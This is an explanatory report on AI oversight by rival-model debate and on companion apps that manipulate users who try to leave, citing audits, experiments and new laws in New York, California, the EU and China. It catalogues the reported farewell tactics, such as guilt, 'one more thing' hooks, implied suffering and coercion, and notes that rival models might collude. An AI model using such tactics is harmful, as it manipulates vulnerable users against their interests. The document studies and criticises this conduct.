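A product could go further by sending each answer to a rival company's model and showing the user a short criticism. The rival would need a reason to be fair, since a company that gained a customer for every successful attack would attack good answers too. The rival would also not mention anything that benefited both companies, just as neither drug company's model mentioned the doctor's unnecessary hours.

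Checking quotations would be easier. Software can confirm that a sentence the chatbot quotes appears in the medical guideline it cites, and a rival can object if the chatbot has taken it out of context. But this doesn't help with questions that no document can settle, such as whether somebody should leave her husband.

The judge's motive is the hardest condition to reproduce outside experiments. Researchers ask judges for the right answer and sometimes pay them for it, while a chatbot user may want sympathy. Many people prefer a chatbot that takes their side, so a company that showed criticism beside every answer could lose them to a company that didn't.

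*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested giving people reasons an AI might be wrong when they trusted it highly, and cites earlier studies in which such counter-explanations reduced over-reliance. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) paired models from rival companies, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, before weaker AI judges. The judges were more accurate in 10 of 12 comparisons when the models worked through their disagreements together than when they debated. That is encouraging if both models are trying to find the right answer, but two companies with a shared interest could settle on an answer that suits them both.

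AI companies don't appear to rely on debate to supervise their own models yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using debate or similar oversight methods in production. Some ChatGPT users already set up a crude form of debate by showing work that ChatGPT has praised to Claude or Gemini, but users only think to do this if they already suspect flattery.

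## Companion apps that hold on to users, and the laws against it

Having a second AI check the first one's claims does little for someone who wants company. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer an AI character that acts as a friend, partner or confidant. They earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so their income depends largely on users coming back. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that Replika and Chai have millions of active users, and that about half of Replika's users in one study had a romantic relationship with their companion. Knox and colleagues cite an estimate that 52% of American teenagers use AI companions at least a few times a month.

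### What the apps reply to a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a companion before they close the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found a farewell in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on the wellness app Flourish and in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. People were more likely to say goodbye the longer they had talked, so a farewell is a sign to the app that an engaged user is about to leave.

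The researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six popular companion apps. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people sorted the 200 replies from each app.

| App | Manipulative replies | Share of farewells |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
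| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. Of the manipulative replies, 34% suggested that the user was leaving too soon, 21% implied that the companion would suffer, 20% pressed her to answer a question, 16% hinted at something she would miss, and 13% implied that she couldn't leave without permission. Only 3% carried on as if she hadn't said goodbye. Some replies combined tactics.

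De Freitas and colleagues call these "real farewells" in their abstract, although no human user took part in the audit. Some of the clinginess may also come from the characters. Users write the characters on Character.ai, for instance, and may have made some of them possessive on purpose. The researchers don't know whether the companies asked for such replies, caused them by rewarding engagement in training, or never noticed them.

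Flourish is a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as a commercial one, and it had no advertising or paid extras at the time. Its clean record shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them, but not that a company that depends on subscriptions or advertising could afford to do the same. Chai is better evidence on that point because it carries advertising and sells premium features, yet it manipulated users less than a quarter as often as PolyBuzz did. Whatever pressure these companies are under, they can still differ widely in how often they manipulate users.

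### Curiosity and anger, but no more enjoyment

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4, then said goodbye. Jessie answered with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

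In another experiment, 1,137 people imagined using a companion app and saw either one of the same manipulative replies or a neutral one. They rated, on scales up to 100, how likely they would be to quit the app and to complain about it to others. The table compares the two experiments.

| Reply to the farewell | Time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit | Intention to complain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
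| Plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the plain goodbye. The paper's headline figure, an increase of "up to 14×", is for the number of messages. The most effective reply kept people 82 seconds longer.

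That reply, the hook, worked by making people curious. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after the manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, which is consistent with people objecting in short bursts. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. A further experiment with 1,160 people compared the hook with a plain goodbye. After a 15-minute chat, the hook raised average curiosity from 52 to 68 out of 100, while the enjoyment people expected from continuing stayed at about 57. The hook kept people from leaving just as well after a five-minute chat, so it doesn't depend on attachment.

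Politeness also kept some participants talking. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In about three-quarters, participants repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they did so politely or otherwise softened their reply. One participant whom Jessie had "grabbed" offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST".

However, these people said goodbye because the researchers told them to once their paid time was up. Someone with their own reason to leave might have ignored Jessie. The hook also has a built-in advantage, because a person has to answer it to hear the "one more thing". And a minute and a half is a small loss. The result matters mainly because the hook would look like an improvement in an A/B test on time spent, even though nobody expected to enjoy the extra time more.

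The needy and coercive replies would harm a company that used them. They raised the intention to quit by 24 and 28 points, and people thought the company more deserving of a lawsuit. The hook held people longest and did the company no detectable harm. Participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but that didn't make them want to quit or complain. In an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas calls tactics that people don't register as manipulative "particularly pernicious".

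If users punish only the crude tactics, competition should push apps away from needy replies and towards hooks. The audit suggests this hasn't happened yet. Replies implying that the companion would suffer were more common than hooks, although they kept users for less time and put more people off. Either the companies weren't tuning their farewells very carefully, or people attached to a companion react differently from people imagining one. Knox and colleagues cite reports from Replika users who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion, so guilt may affect people more after a year with a companion than after 15 minutes.

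### Relief from loneliness and the effects of longer use

A companion company could answer that extra time with a companion is good for a lonely person, and there is evidence for part of this. In an earlier study, De Freitas and others had 314 people talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day over a week, and reported that companions can relieve loneliness because people feel heard.

Longer studies are less encouraging. The UK AI Security Institute's month-long trial found no lasting benefit from emotional conversations, and people who used Ibrahim and colleagues' flattering chatbot for three weeks ended up slightly less satisfied with the company of other people. Neither result contradicts the finding on loneliness. A companion could make each evening easier without making the user's life less lonely, and researchers can't detect the difference in a one-week study.

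The benefit also doesn't justify the manipulative farewells. People in the loneliness study felt better after sessions of a fixed length, and De Freitas told Karpas that chatbots could in theory offer the benefits without the manipulation. Nobody has measured how lonely people fare over several months with a companion app that lets them leave freely, compared with one that pressures them to stay.

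The stakes are much higher for a small group of users. Earlier research that De Freitas and colleagues cite found that a small percentage of companion users disclose a mental health crisis, and that the apps often give inadequate or even harmful replies.

Another problem Knox and colleagues identify is that a relationship with an AI companion has no natural end. They quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to his companion if he could no longer talk to her. Some Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, were designed to end the relationship gently: the pet grows up, finds a partner and moves out. A company that depends on return visits has little reason to copy this design. Abrupt endings can also hurt users. Replika's users described something like grief when the company removed erotic role-play, as did GPT-4o's users when they lost that model.

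### Why it is hard to stop alone

Suppose a user splits an hour each evening between two companion apps that each earn money by the minute. The numbers below are invented and show how many minutes one of the apps gets.

| | Rival uses hooks | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| App uses hooks | 35 | 42 |
| App doesn't | 22 | 30 |

An app gets more of the user's time by using hooks, whether or not its rival uses them. When both apps use them, each gets 35 minutes. Together that is ten minutes more than if neither did, and the extra time comes out of the user's sleep. If only one app gives up hooks, it drops to 22 minutes, and its user still encounters them on the other app. If a rule makes both apps give them up, each loses only five minutes.

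Companies therefore lose much less by showing restraint when a common rule binds them all, but they still lose something and may lobby against the rule. It also needs enforcement, because an app that went back to hooks while its rival obeyed would gain 12 minutes per user. The penalty must outweigh that gain.

The argument applies only to tactics that users tolerate. A company whose companion pretends to grab users by the arm may gain customers by stopping, even if no law requires it to. No one has tested the argument's central assumption, that an app that doesn't manipulate users loses them to one that does, because all of the experiments on farewells involved a single chatbot.

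### Reminders that the companion is a machine

New York's first companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. It covers AI systems that simulate a sustained human relationship. According to Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards For AI Companions Are Now In Effect*, companies must tell users at the start of every interaction, and at least every three hours in a long one, that they aren't talking to a human. They must also make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. The state attorney general can seek court orders and penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

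Since the start of 2026, California's SB 243 has required companion app companies to block conversations about suicide and self-harm, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. Every three hours, the companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

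A company can obey both laws and keep the hook, because the hook needs only a minute or so and the reminder comes after three hours. The reminder tells users that they are talking to a chatbot, but Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that very few users fail to realise this, and that knowing it doesn't change how they respond. The crisis rules are more useful. A user in danger is unlikely to compare apps by how well they handle suicide, so competition alone gives companies little reason to handle it well.

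When New York's law took effect, enforcement began with an open letter from Governor Kathy Hochul warning AI companies about their new duties, and Attorney General Letitia James promised to hold them accountable, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025). In a much larger action in October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under older consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

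### Bans on manipulation in Europe and New York

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation. National authorities enforce these rules and can fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

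De Freitas and colleagues think that manipulative farewells fit legal definitions such as this one. The user has decided to leave and the reply changes her decision, so the first conditions seem likely to be met. The harm condition is harder to meet, since one delayed goodbye does no significant harm. A regulator would probably have to prove that hundreds of them had caused somebody to lose sleep, a job or friends. The ban applies to every competitor and carries a penalty large enough to matter to large companies, but it may rarely apply to a tactic that works by small delays.

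New York passed a stricter law for users under 18, which Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers most general chatbots as well as companion apps. Among the features it bans, as listed in The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026), are:

- presenting the chatbot as human, alive or capable of human emotions
- claiming a personal or professional relationship with the user
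- making emotional appeals
- flattering the user or acting sycophantically
- asking about the user's emotions more than her request requires
- drawing on personal matters she mentioned in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before
- encouraging her to isolate herself or keep the conversations secret

Companies must do more to check users' ages than take their word for it. Sheppard's *New York Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That Interact With Kids* (2026) reports that only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The penalties could add up quickly for an app with many young users.

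An app would clearly break this law by telling a child "I exist solely for you," but it might not by saying "I want to say one more thing," because that message contains no flattery or obvious emotional appeal. The law's clause on engagement covers only features that override the chatbot's safety guardrails.

The ban on flattery will be difficult to apply because the law doesn't define flattery or sycophancy (The Indian Express, *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*). Every model that Conlon and Schwardmann tested favoured the user's inclination, so a court could find all of them sycophantic or none. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Boston 25 News). The industry group Tech:NYC also objects to the vague wording, and warns against cutting children off from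 tools that help them learn (Geo News, *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots*, 2026). The memory rule carries that risk, because a tutor that remembers a pupil's fear of exams could use it to teach her better as well as to keep her talking.

California took a different approach in September 2026. It now requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show what they did about those risks, and submit to an independent audit. An auditor could object to a feature that keeps users engaged in a way legislators hadn't anticipated, if the auditor looks for it.

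### China's rule on letting users leave

Five Chinese government agencies issued rules on human-like AI services in April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, and most of them protect adults as well as children. One rule covers manipulative farewells almost exactly. When a user asks to leave by button, voice or keyword, the provider must stop promptly and must not keep the user there by continuing the conversation, so replying "One more thing" would break the rule.

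Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists several bans. Providers may not pander to users so much that users become dependent and their real relationships suffer, or emotionally manipulate them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. They may not design a service to replace social contact or induce addiction, and may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. The full text, translated into Japanese by the law firm City-Yuwa as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), also requires a reminder for every user after each two hours of continuous use. The rules also ban content that violates "socialist core values", so they extend political censorship as well as consumer protection.

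A company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, risks a fine of only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed. A large app could earn this back very quickly from the tactics that keep users from leaving. The authorities' power to suspend new registrations or order a service to close matters more. Providers must also submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, and app stores must check that they have done so.

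In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), Xin Yanyan of Fudan University compares a draft of these rules with the first New York and California laws. In her account, American law leaves the relationship up to the user and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and regulates how the apps are designed. New York's newer law narrows that difference, but only for minors.

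Large Chinese companies changed their products before the rules took effect. ByteDance said it would remove custom agents on 15 July from Doubao, which has more than 300 million monthly users. Alibaba planned to disable Qwen's human-like and user-created agents on 10 July, and Tencent had made a similar change to Yuanbao in June. These features let people turn a general chatbot into a tutor, a role-playing character or a companion with a fixed personality. Chen (2026) reports in *Are we human?* that ByteDance attributed the change to "product function adjustments", but the timing leaves little doubt that the rules influenced the decision. Because the rules bound all three companies, none had to worry that the other two would keep these features and take its users.

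It is less clear that users are better off. Doubao's notice directed people to a separate companion app, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*, so ByteDance appears to have moved its companions rather than given them up. Alibaba told Qwen users they would lose access to their earlier conversations. For someone attached to an agent, that is the kind of abrupt ending that upset Replika's users. People who had built a tutor lost it too. The shutdowns show that a common rule can make rivals drop a popular feature at the same time. Researchers could test whether the rule also changes how the remaining companions treat their users by repeating the audit of 1,200 farewells, this time on Chinese apps.
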